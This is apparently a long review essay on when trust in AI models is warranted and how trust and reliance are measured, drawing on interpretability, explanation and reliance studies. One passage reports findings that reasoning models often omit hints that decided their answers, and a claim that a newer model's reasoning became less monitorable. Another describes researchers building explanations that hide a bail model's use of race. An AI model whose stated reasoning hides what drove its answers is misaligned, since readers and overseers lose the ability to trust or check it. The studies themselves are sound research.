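1. A contract concerns what the model does, so one can express it as a measurable property of the model's outputs over some range of inputs.
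2. Judging whether the model is trustworthy means estimating $P(\text{success on the contract}\mid\mathcal{B})$, where $\mathcal{B}$ is the available evidence about its behaviour. Shen calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate.
3. Anyone who can run the model on any input can gather this evidence without looking inside. Interpretability is therefore unnecessary.
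4. Looking inside seldom settles how a complicated system will behave. Programmers who can read every line of their code still test it, and regulators want trials of a drug even when the theory behind it is good. Interpretability is therefore insufficient.

His examples of trust without interpretability are persuasive. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who at first check their pulse by hand gradually come to trust their pacemakers.

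The pacemaker also weakens the other half of Shen's claim, that running a model is necessary for trust, because no patient can run a pacemaker at will. If running it is necessary, it must be enough that somebody else has done it. Shen also concedes that for simple models and simple contracts, knowing the inner workings can be enough for trust. A lawyer who can read a program's 40 rules might never need to run it. Shen appeals to a theorem in computer science that some questions about a program's behaviour can't be answered without running it. The theorem isn't enough to support his claim, because no finite number of runs settles what a program does on every possible input either.

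Shen's argument does establish that a tester can learn from a model's behaviour whether it deserves trust. That doesn't settle whether the user will trust it, and Shen himself notes that being able to evaluate a model doesn't guarantee trust in it.

### When conditions change

One reply to Shen is that a track record only covers the conditions that produced it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using messages from old internet newsgroups. It was right on 94.0% of the test messages but on only 57.3% of 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing gives 50%. Using LIME, they found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

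The researchers then removed many such words and trained a second version, which scored lower on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by the newsgroup score would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, were good at picking the better one after reading explanations of a few predictions from each.

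Shen can answer that the 57.3% is itself a behavioural result, because the researchers got it by running the classifier on new data. "At will" includes running the model under new conditions, which he recommends. On this view, the mistake was to generalise from a test on newsgroup messages to all texts.

That answer works in principle, but the tester has to know which conditions to try. If a flaw affects one lease question in a thousand, a tester who draws questions at random needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. A lawyer reading the association's rules might spot rule 17 in an afternoon. A flaw that matters little today may also matter much more next year if a large landlord starts to use the affected kind of lease.

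Shen largely accepts this. He grants that interpretability can produce evidence from little or no data, that it helps when nobody has defined the contract exactly, and that it is especially good at revealing limitations. If a classifier of kitchen photographs recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon, one can predict that it will fail on sauce without spoons. Sensible-looking reasons are much weaker grounds for predicting that a model will succeed. Only testing can show that it is accurate, even if it has dozens of such reasons.

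So Shen is right that interpretability isn't strictly necessary, but it makes a large difference in practice. Inspection helps testers decide where to look, and without it some failures go unnoticed until they harm someone.

### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

Shen's argument does not show what ordinary users do when they can see inside a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a simple model. The model multiplied each feature of a flat by a fixed amount and added the results. Some participants saw these amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight features, but the researchers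 chose flats for which both versions nearly always gave the same prediction, so that only the presentation differed.

The researchers also tested whether participants would notice a bad prediction, using a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The second and third bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the prediction, which was far too high. Participants who could see the amounts had the information they needed to catch the error.

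In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's workings showed that they understood it by guessing its predictions better than the other groups did. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, though following it more closely would have made them more accurate. On the three-bathroom flat, people who saw the workings corrected the model less than people who didn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results.

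In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before they saw any model, and the difference in corrections disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, tested whether the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Without a warning, people who saw the workings again corrected the model less. When a message pointed out the unusual combination, everyone corrected the model more, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

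This fits information overload but doesn't prove it, since a warning would also help people who missed the combination for another reason. The result also comes from only one model, one task and two or three unusual flats.

People's failure to notice the mistake explains the study's results better than excessive trust does, though Shen cites the study as evidence that people trust transparent models too much. If seeing the workings had raised trust in general, people should also have followed the transparent model more closely on the ordinary flats, and they didn't.

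Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trap by looking at the same workings and seeing from the model's amounts that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. The participants could inspect the model just as fully, but they were trying to price a flat, while the researchers were looking for a failure.

### Explanations that make all advice more persuasive

An explanation of a single answer is quicker to read than a whole model, and in principle it should help a user accept good advice and reject bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out a flaw in much of the earlier evidence for this benefit. In the studies they tabulated, explanations made people more accurate, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. If the AI is much better than the person, anything that makes her agree with it more often will raise her accuracy, even a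 longer sentence or a nicer typeface.

The study therefore used tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Across three tasks, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

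On every task, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlighted words.

Although total accuracy did not change, explanations made people more accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a small percentage gain on those can cancel out a much larger percentage loss on the other 8. One more correct decision among the 42 raises accuracy on them by 2.4 percentage points, while one more mistake among the 8 lowers accuracy on them by 12.5 points, and total accuracy stays the same. But if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice, as it does for a tenant who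 could lose a month's rent, she ends up worse off.

The book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

They also tested an explanation that, when the AI's confidence was low, highlighted evidence for the opposite answer as well as for the AI's own. People then agreed with the AI less often in uncertain cases, as intended, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues' matched wording did not improve accuracy either.

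### Explanations that hide the reasons

The explanations in those experiments were meant to be accurate, whereas Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built misleading ones. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should and shouldn't use to decide who gets bail. The students overwhelmingly rejected race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

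They also wrote three explanations of this model, each a short list of rules that gave the same output as the model in at least 97% of cases. This rate of agreement is an explanation's *fidelity*. Forty-one of the students went on to a second stage, where each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
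|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the two wanted facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between roughly one in ten and more than two in three is too large to dismiss. In their written reasons, the students also cited whether race and gender appeared.

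Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity, meaning it always gives the same answer as the model, and still misrepresent how the model decides. Suppose two facts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value in the data. The model answers "yes" if $x_2\ge 0$, and the explanation answers "yes" if $x_1\ge 0$. They agree on every real case, even though the model uses a forbidden fact and the explanation uses an acceptable one. In real data the two facts match less closely, but one can still stand in for the other, as where someone lives can for race.

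Fidelity therefore measures whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs on familiar cases, not whether it gives the model's reasons. Shen's preferred method does better because a tester can run the model on invented cases, such as $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$. The explanation predicts "yes" and the model answers "no", which exposes the substitution. Letting people ask their own questions may help for the same reason. Another six students explored the bail model through an interactive tool that could show how it treated different races and genders, and only one trusted the model.

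### Explanations and sources in a chatbot's answers

A chatbot's explanation is usually just more text from the same model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how such text affects readers. In the study, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Theta gave each answer alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

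The first two columns of figures below give the share of people who agreed with Theta. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how often people would be right if Theta were right on half the questions, as in the experiment, or on nine in ten, assuming people reacted the same way.

| Added to the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's accuracy, Theta right 50% | People's accuracy, Theta right 90% |
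|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When Theta gave answers without explanations or sources, people agreed more with the wrong ones, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people get right unaided. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Only sources helped people distinguish between them, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones.

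Even so, explanations do better than sources in the last column. When a model is usually right, readers can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often, which is the effect Bansal and colleagues warned about. A company that measured only its users' overall accuracy could conclude that explanations help people judge answers, when they only make people agree more often.

Readers couldn't tell good justifications from bad ones. When Theta explained its answer, they rated how well it justified that answer at 5.52 on a scale from 1 to 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. They were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question after reading an explanation, whether or not the answer was right.

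The sources worked even though people opened at least one of them in only 22 to 28% of cases. Some who did found that the source contradicted the answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had then gone with the source. Others took the presence of links as a sign of quality. Every link in the experiment was real and relevant, but that habit could mislead people using a chatbot that invents its sources.

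Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and people relied less on those answers. One explanation put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Whether readers act on a contradiction may depend on how they think of the model. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 604 people in which a five-minute video presenting language models as machines made viewers less likely to rely on inconsistent answers.

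### Written reasoning as an explanation

Kim and colleagues produced Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. ChatGPT wrote a fluent justification for each. They point out that such text describes why an answer is supposed to be correct, which may not be why the model gave it.

A reader can use the text in either way. If the tenant's model quotes her notice clause and counts two months from it, she can compare the quotation with her lease and check the count. She is then using the text as an argument, and its origin doesn't matter. If she instead takes it as a record of how the model decided, she needs it to be *faithful*, meaning that it describes what produced the answer. She can't tell whether it is faithful by reading it more carefully.

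The answer does depend on the long reasoning that many current models write first, which may make that reasoning look safer, but it can still leave out something that influenced both. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the study checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

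If the reasoning mentions a remark in only 25% of the cases where the remark decided the answer, the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose the tenant adds to her question that her landlord thinks the answer is two months, and that such remarks decide 20 out of every 100 answers. The reasoning would mention the remark in 5 of those 20 cases. Of the 95 replies that don't mention it, 15, or 16%, would still depend on it. Finding no mention of the landlord's opinion would therefore lower the probability that it decided the answer only from 20% to 16%. She would learn more by asking the question several times without the remark and seeing whether the answer changed.

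Newer models don't necessarily make this easier. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader can tell less from it about what the model is doing. This doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is less faithful, since it could also be harder to follow because it is shorter or stranger. Either way, readers have reason to check the argument itself and not assume that it gives the model's actual reasons.

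### When inspection does support warranted trust

Inspection makes trust warranted only if a worse model looks worse to the inspector and the user adjusts their trust to match what the inspector finds. Both conditions were met for most of the students in the wolf-and-husky experiment. The first was not met in the bail experiment, because the misleading rules would have looked just as good whatever facts the model used.

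The user doesn't have to inspect the program personally. A tenant who can't read the association's rules can rely on a lawyer who has read them. The lawyer's trust is then intrinsic and the tenant's extrinsic. The tenant needs to understand only the lawyer's conclusion, for example that the program is sound for leases signed since 2015.

An expert's approval is useful only if the expert would have rejected a bad model. The bail experiment gives a rough idea of how much this depends on what the expert sees. Suppose half of all models are bad and experts approve 95% of the good ones, a figure the study didn't measure. If they also approve 9.1% of the bad ones, as the students did when they saw the model's actual rules, about 91% of approved models are good. If they approve 88% of the bad ones, as the students did when they saw the most misleading explanation, only about 52% of approved models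 are good, compared with 50% without inspection. Even a well-qualified inspector may therefore add little if they see only what the developer has chosen to show.

Shen proposes that developers present evidence about a model's behaviour to users as lawyers present evidence to a jury. The comparison is useful, but a jury hears from both sides, and a developer has a reason to stress a model's strengths. Shen does ask developers to report weaknesses too, and adds that a user who depends on someone else's AI has to trust that person's aims as well as the system. An independent inspector who can examine the model and run it on cases she chooses removes part of the need to trust the developer's aims.

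Inspection and testing also work better together than alone. The bathroom amounts, the header words and the snow each indicated a class of cases where the model would fail, and running the model on such cases showed how badly. A report that names those cases is more useful to the tenant than a general verdict that the model is transparent or trustworthy, because she learns which answers to check. A new inspection can also show her if the next version of the model fails on different cases.

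## Measuring trust without measuring something else

To find out whether publishing its rules made people trust the program more, the tenants' association could send out a questionnaire, count how many tenants act on the program's answers, or count how many still open their leases. Researchers face the same choice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that experiments on AI advice commonly measure trust by how often people agree with the AI, how accurate their final answers are, and their self-reports.

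| Measure | What it records | What can change it while trust stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | How a person rates her attitude to the system | The wording of the items, and what she has just read |
| User's estimate | How likely she thinks one answer is to be right | How much she already knows about the question |
| Agreement | How often her final answer matches the model's | How often she would have given that answer anyway |
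| Switching | How often she drops her own answer for the model's | How sure she was of her own answer |
| Checking | Whether she looks at a source before deciding | Her time, the stakes, and how easy the source is to open |
| Interview | How she describes and explains her trust | What she remembers, and what she means by the word |

### Asking people about their trust

A questionnaire comes closest to measuring trust as an attitude, but its items may cover several things at once. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, averaged 11 items into one score for trust in AI health information. Separate items covered whether AI assistants provide such information effectively, whether they are interested in the user's well-being, and whether the user would give them her name, address and phone number. Someone who thinks the answers are excellent but would never give a chatbot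 her address gets a middling score.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), one of the three trust questions was whether people trusted the system's information to be correct, which is close to a user's estimate. The study also had people play a game for money. Each player had 100 points and could send any number to the AI, which received triple that number and decided how many to return. Sending points pays off only if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives, so the number sent fits the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. But players knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points. Their choice depended on whether they expected it to share, which has little to do with whether its answers are correct, and some may have sent more because they liked to gamble.

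Open-ended survey answers show how differently people use the word "trust". Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, with many open questions about false answers from chatbots. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the information had to be correct. This percentage seems to combine the probability that an answer is correct with the stakes. It can't be that probability alone, because the chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on how much the reader needs it to be right.

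The survey also affected the trust it was measuring. It included an example of a false answer, and some people who hadn't known about such errors wrote that they now trusted chatbots less. The 31% who reported a significant loss of trust probably include people who lost that trust while taking the survey.

Interviews can reveal reasons that counts of behaviour miss. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports think-aloud sessions and interviews in which students trusted their teachers and teaching assistants more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. A researcher who only counted questions would have concluded that the students trusted AI more.

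### Agreement can rise while trust stays the same

Suppose a housing adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions from tenants, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer. Alone, she gets 80 right. The model gets 60 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. When they disagree, she takes the model's answer half the time, without being able to tell which of them is right. The developer then installs a version that gets 90 right but writes in the same style. Nobody tells her about the change, and she treats the new version as she did the old one.

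| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they agree from the start | 56 | 74 |
| Questions on which they disagree | 44 | 26 |
| Disagreements in which she switches | 22 | 13 |
| Final answers that match the model's | 78% | 87% |
| Final answers that are right | 70% | 85% |
| Her trust rating, out of 100 | 60 | 60 |

The user's agreement with the model rises by nine points because the updated model more often gives the answer she had already reached. Her accuracy rises too. Someone who saw only these two figures might report that the update had increased her trust, although she hasn't noticed the change.

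Switching is a better measure here, but the result depends on the denominator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines the switch fraction as the percentage of decisions that a person changes after seeing the advice. By that definition, her switch fraction falls from 22% to 13%, as if she trusted the new model less. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts only decisions where the person and the model initially disagreed, which gives 50% for both models.

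Experiments show how much people's agreement with a model depends on its accuracy. When no uncertainty was displayed, participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study agreed with about 82% of the model's right answers and about half of its wrong ones. Half of the answers were wrong, so participants agreed with about two thirds overall. If 90% of the answers had been right and participants had reacted the same way, they would have agreed with nearly 80%.

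### Warnings, highlights and evidence displays

Three studies from 2026 each used several measures and got different results from them. In a preregistered experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 500 American adults either the usual line "AI can make mistakes" or a set of cards describing specific risks of language models. Everyone then looked at five sample conversations about health. Trust averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. But people's confidence in deciding when to use a language model for health information was about the same, at 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards (p = .227).

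The experiment didn't measure reliance, so it doesn't show that warnings lower trust without changing reliance. The second result comes from a single question about how confident people felt in their own decisions, and a confident person may still decide badly. Among those who saw only the usual line, people who knew least about language models reported the most trust and confidence. For them, lower confidence might have been an improvement. The researchers measured this knowledge with only two questions, so the comparison is rough.

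Villavicencio and colleagues did record behaviour. Their 192 participants each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model, and could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one score for the whole response. A third saw a diagram of the claims behind the answer with a score for each, which the researchers call relation-level uncertainty. The fourth saw token-level uncertainty, with words of low internal probability highlighted.

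| | No uncertainty shown | Whole response | Relation-level | Token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Only the highlighted words significantly raised agreement. The increase was about six points for both right and wrong answers, so accuracy didn't improve. The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Trust ratings at the end did not differ significantly between the groups. A researcher who measured trust by agreement would conclude that the highlighted words raised it, one who measured it by how rarely people checked would conclude that the diagram did,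 and one who used the questionnaire would find no significant effect.

People may check less without trusting the model more. The diagram may have given them what they would otherwise have looked up, or taken up their time. One participant said the AI tool already summarised "all key information". Participants also rated their confidence in the model's answers, but the paper gives two conflicting sets of averages. The group that saw the diagram had the lowest confidence of the four groups in one set and the highest in the other, so the ratings can't show whether the diagram increased trust. The displays also differed in the source of their scores as well as their level of detail, since the scores for words came from internal probabilities and the others from the model's own statements.

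*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that breaks a model's answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from the source papers. It also marks claims that lack support and points the papers make but the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers from NASA each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with the interface and one with ordinary citations. Their trust in the language model was lower with the interface (3.68 on a seven-point scale) than with ordinary citations (4.22, p = .015).

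Behaviour did not change in the same way. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

$$\text{reliance}=1-\frac{\text{number of word edits}}{\text{number of words in the longer version}}$$

The count excludes common words such as "the". A draft that nobody edited scores 1, and one in which the researcher replaced a quarter of the words scores 0.75. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = .313).

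The researchers describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour. The most likely reason seems to be lack of time. They had suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half of the participants mentioned time constraints. The study had 26 participants and their scores varied widely, so it could also have missed a moderate change.

The measure also gives the same score of 1 to someone who checks every claim and finds them all correct and to someone who submits the draft unread. One participant made no edits but asked the system several questions to verify its responses. Someone who corrects a single disastrously wrong number also scores nearly 1.

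### Scoring reliance by who was right

None of these measures shows whether people relied on the right answers. The simplest way to score that is to count accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. But this also counts cases where the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The housing adviser's final answers match 24 of the old model's 40 wrong answers, but she had already made the same mistake on 8 of those, so the model changed her answer for the worse only 16 times.

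To separate influence from coincidence, researchers record the person's answer before and after the advice and score only the disagreements. Raees and Papangelis credit the two standard scores to Schemmer and colleagues (2023):

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the model's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the model was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which she kept her own answer, out of those where she was right at first and the model was wrong.

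The adviser scores 50% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance with the old model (6 of 12 and 16 of 32) and again with the new one (9 of 18 and 4 of 8). Unlike agreement, these scores don't rise just because the model improved. They also show that she can't tell good advice from bad. Anyone who switches in a share $s$ of disagreements, regardless of who is right, has an expected relative AI reliance of $s$ and a relative self-reliance of $1-s$. These add up to 100% for any $s$, so only a total above 100% shows that someone is choosing between good and bad advice better than chance.

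Using both scores also shows which kind of reliance an intervention affects. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), the study that proposed the scores found that explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance, meaning they did not measurably help people reject wrong advice.

### Relying too often, or on the wrong answers

Two people can accept the same number of wrong answers, one because she follows the model too often and the other because she follows it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure these failures separately in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when it disagrees with her, and compare her results with those of a decision-maker who uses the same information perfectly.

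Let $B$ be the person's average payoff, $R$ the ideal decision-maker's, and $R_0$ the better of always following the AI and always following oneself. Let $R_m$ be the best payoff possible for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as this person does. Then

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}$$

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong cases. Dividing by $R-R_0$ expresses each as a fraction of what a perfect combination of person and AI could gain.

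Suppose two advisers, Dora and Emil, each disagree with a model on 40 yes-or-no questions. Twenty are about deposits, where the model is right 16 times, and 20 are about notice periods, where the adviser is right 16 times. The topic is the only clue to who is right. An ideal decision-maker would follow the model on deposits and her own judgment on notice periods, and get 32 right. Always following the model would get 20 right, as would never following it. Dora follows the model on all the deposit questions and half the notice questions. Emil follows it on half of each.

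| | Follows the model | Right answers | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 20 of 40 | 32 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Dora | 30 of 40 | 26 | 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Emil | 20 of 40 | 20 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Emil follows the model exactly as often as he should, but the simplest scoring would mark him as over-reliant, along with Dora, because he accepts 10 wrong answers and she accepts 12. He would do better if he knew that the model is good on deposits and bad on notice periods, but not if he simply trusted it less. Appropriate reliance shouldn't be measured against an error rate of zero, because even the ideal decision-maker accepts four wrong answers and rejects four right ones that nobody could have picked out.

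Guo and colleagues applied the method to Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school questions, described in the previous section. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of that loss is uncertain, because almost every question was unique and the researchers had to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could have known. For their main estimate, they assumed she knew the right answers, which exaggerates what anyone could achieve, but they report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

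All these scores need a first answer from the person, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. Outside the laboratory, people often ask a model because they have no answer. The tenant had no view about her notice period before she asked, so relative AI reliance and self-reliance aren't defined for her. Asking her to guess first would make them computable, but it might change how she treats the reply.

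### Claims that name the wrong quantity

A measure can have "trust" in its name without measuring users' trust. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang et al., 2018) proposed a "trust score" for a classifier's predictions. The score is the distance from the new case to the nearest class the classifier didn't predict, divided by the distance to the class it did predict. If a photograph labelled "husky" lies at a distance of 2 from the training photographs of huskies and 6 from those of wolves, its trust score is 3. Computing the score requires data points and a way to measure distance, but no user, so a high score can't show that anyone trusts the classifier, or would be right to trust it with a particular job. If tests support it, a report can say that predictions with higher trust scores were more often right.

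Better accuracy or calibration also doesn't show that users trust a model more. Suppose a developer announces that an update "increases user trust" because it cut the expected calibration error from 0.20 to 0.05. Users may never see the probabilities, and if they do, their trust may not change, as in the rain and loan experiments. The developer could correctly write, "The model's stated confidence now matches its accuracy more closely on these questions, but we did not measure users' trust."

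How often people accept an AI's recommendations can also reflect something other than trust. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with varying amounts of help from an AI. According to Guo and colleagues, Lai and Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations, and concluded that trust rose when people received more information from it. The data show only that people accepted more recommendations. The AI was so much better at the task that participants in every condition would have done better by always following it. Some may have accepted its advice because they knew they were guessing, whatever they thought of the AI.

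Higher trust is a success only if users were trusting the model too little, but a report may present it as a success in itself. If a new interface raises trust ratings from 60 to 75, the report should also give the model's measured performance on the task and show whether trust and performance moved closer together.

Claims that lower trust is better calibrated need the same evidence. Zhou and colleagues describe their warnings as a way to correct miscalibrated trust, partly because people who knew little about language models ended up closer to those who knew more. This assumes that the better-informed people had the right amount of trust, which the experiment did not test. Martin-Boyle and colleagues likewise present the drop in trust with PaperTrail as evidence that it helps calibrate trust, but they did not measure how much trust the model deserved. Both studies support the claim that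 trust fell, but showing that it became better calibrated would require comparing it with what the model can do or, for warranted trust, using the three-step test of changing the model's capability.

### What conversation logs show

Logs avoid some of the problems of experiments, because they record people using chatbots for their own purposes. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, paired 489,283 chatbot answers from two collections of real conversations with the user's next message. They kept the 368,644 pairs in which the user replied to something that could be checked. A language model then sorted the replies into *checking* (asking for evidence or confirmation), *challenging* (disputing the answer or offering a correction) and *accepting* (carrying on without doing either). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers and accepted the rest.

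Researchers can use logs at this scale to see how behaviour varies with the task and with the wording of an answer. Users were more likely to repeatedly check or challenge answers when getting technical help than when getting help with writing. They were also slightly more likely to check answers that contained words of uncertainty. About 32% of answers invoked an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written web address, so users often had no link to follow.

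The 71.3% who accepted did not necessarily trust the answer. If the tenant reads "two months", opens her lease, finds the clause and then asks for help with the letter, the log records acceptance. If she disbelieves the answer and leaves, her reaction is missing from the data, because Biswas and Lin can only classify users who send another message. If she doubts the answer but asks about deposits because she has given up on the first question, she may be counted as accepting or left out of the analysis. The logs don't record clicks on sources, searches in another window, or what she eventually sends her landlord.

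Checking is also an ambiguous sign of trust. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may distrust the answer, or she may trust the model enough to value its confirmation. Someone with a month's rent at stake has more reason to ask than someone who is just curious, even if both trust the model equally. Users might also challenge the model less often because it is making fewer mistakes, just as the housing adviser agreed with it more often though her trust had not changed.

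One person reviewed samples of the replies that the language model had labeled as checking or challenging, and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels. Nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed. The conversations come from people who published them or agreed to share them, and those people may differ from other users.

Better labels would still describe only messages, and a user who believes an answer can send the same message as one who doesn't. To tell these users apart, researchers would have to ask some of them, soon after they read an answer, how likely they think it is to be right and what they plan to do with it. These self-reports would have the weaknesses of other questionnaires, but researchers could compare them with what those users then did.
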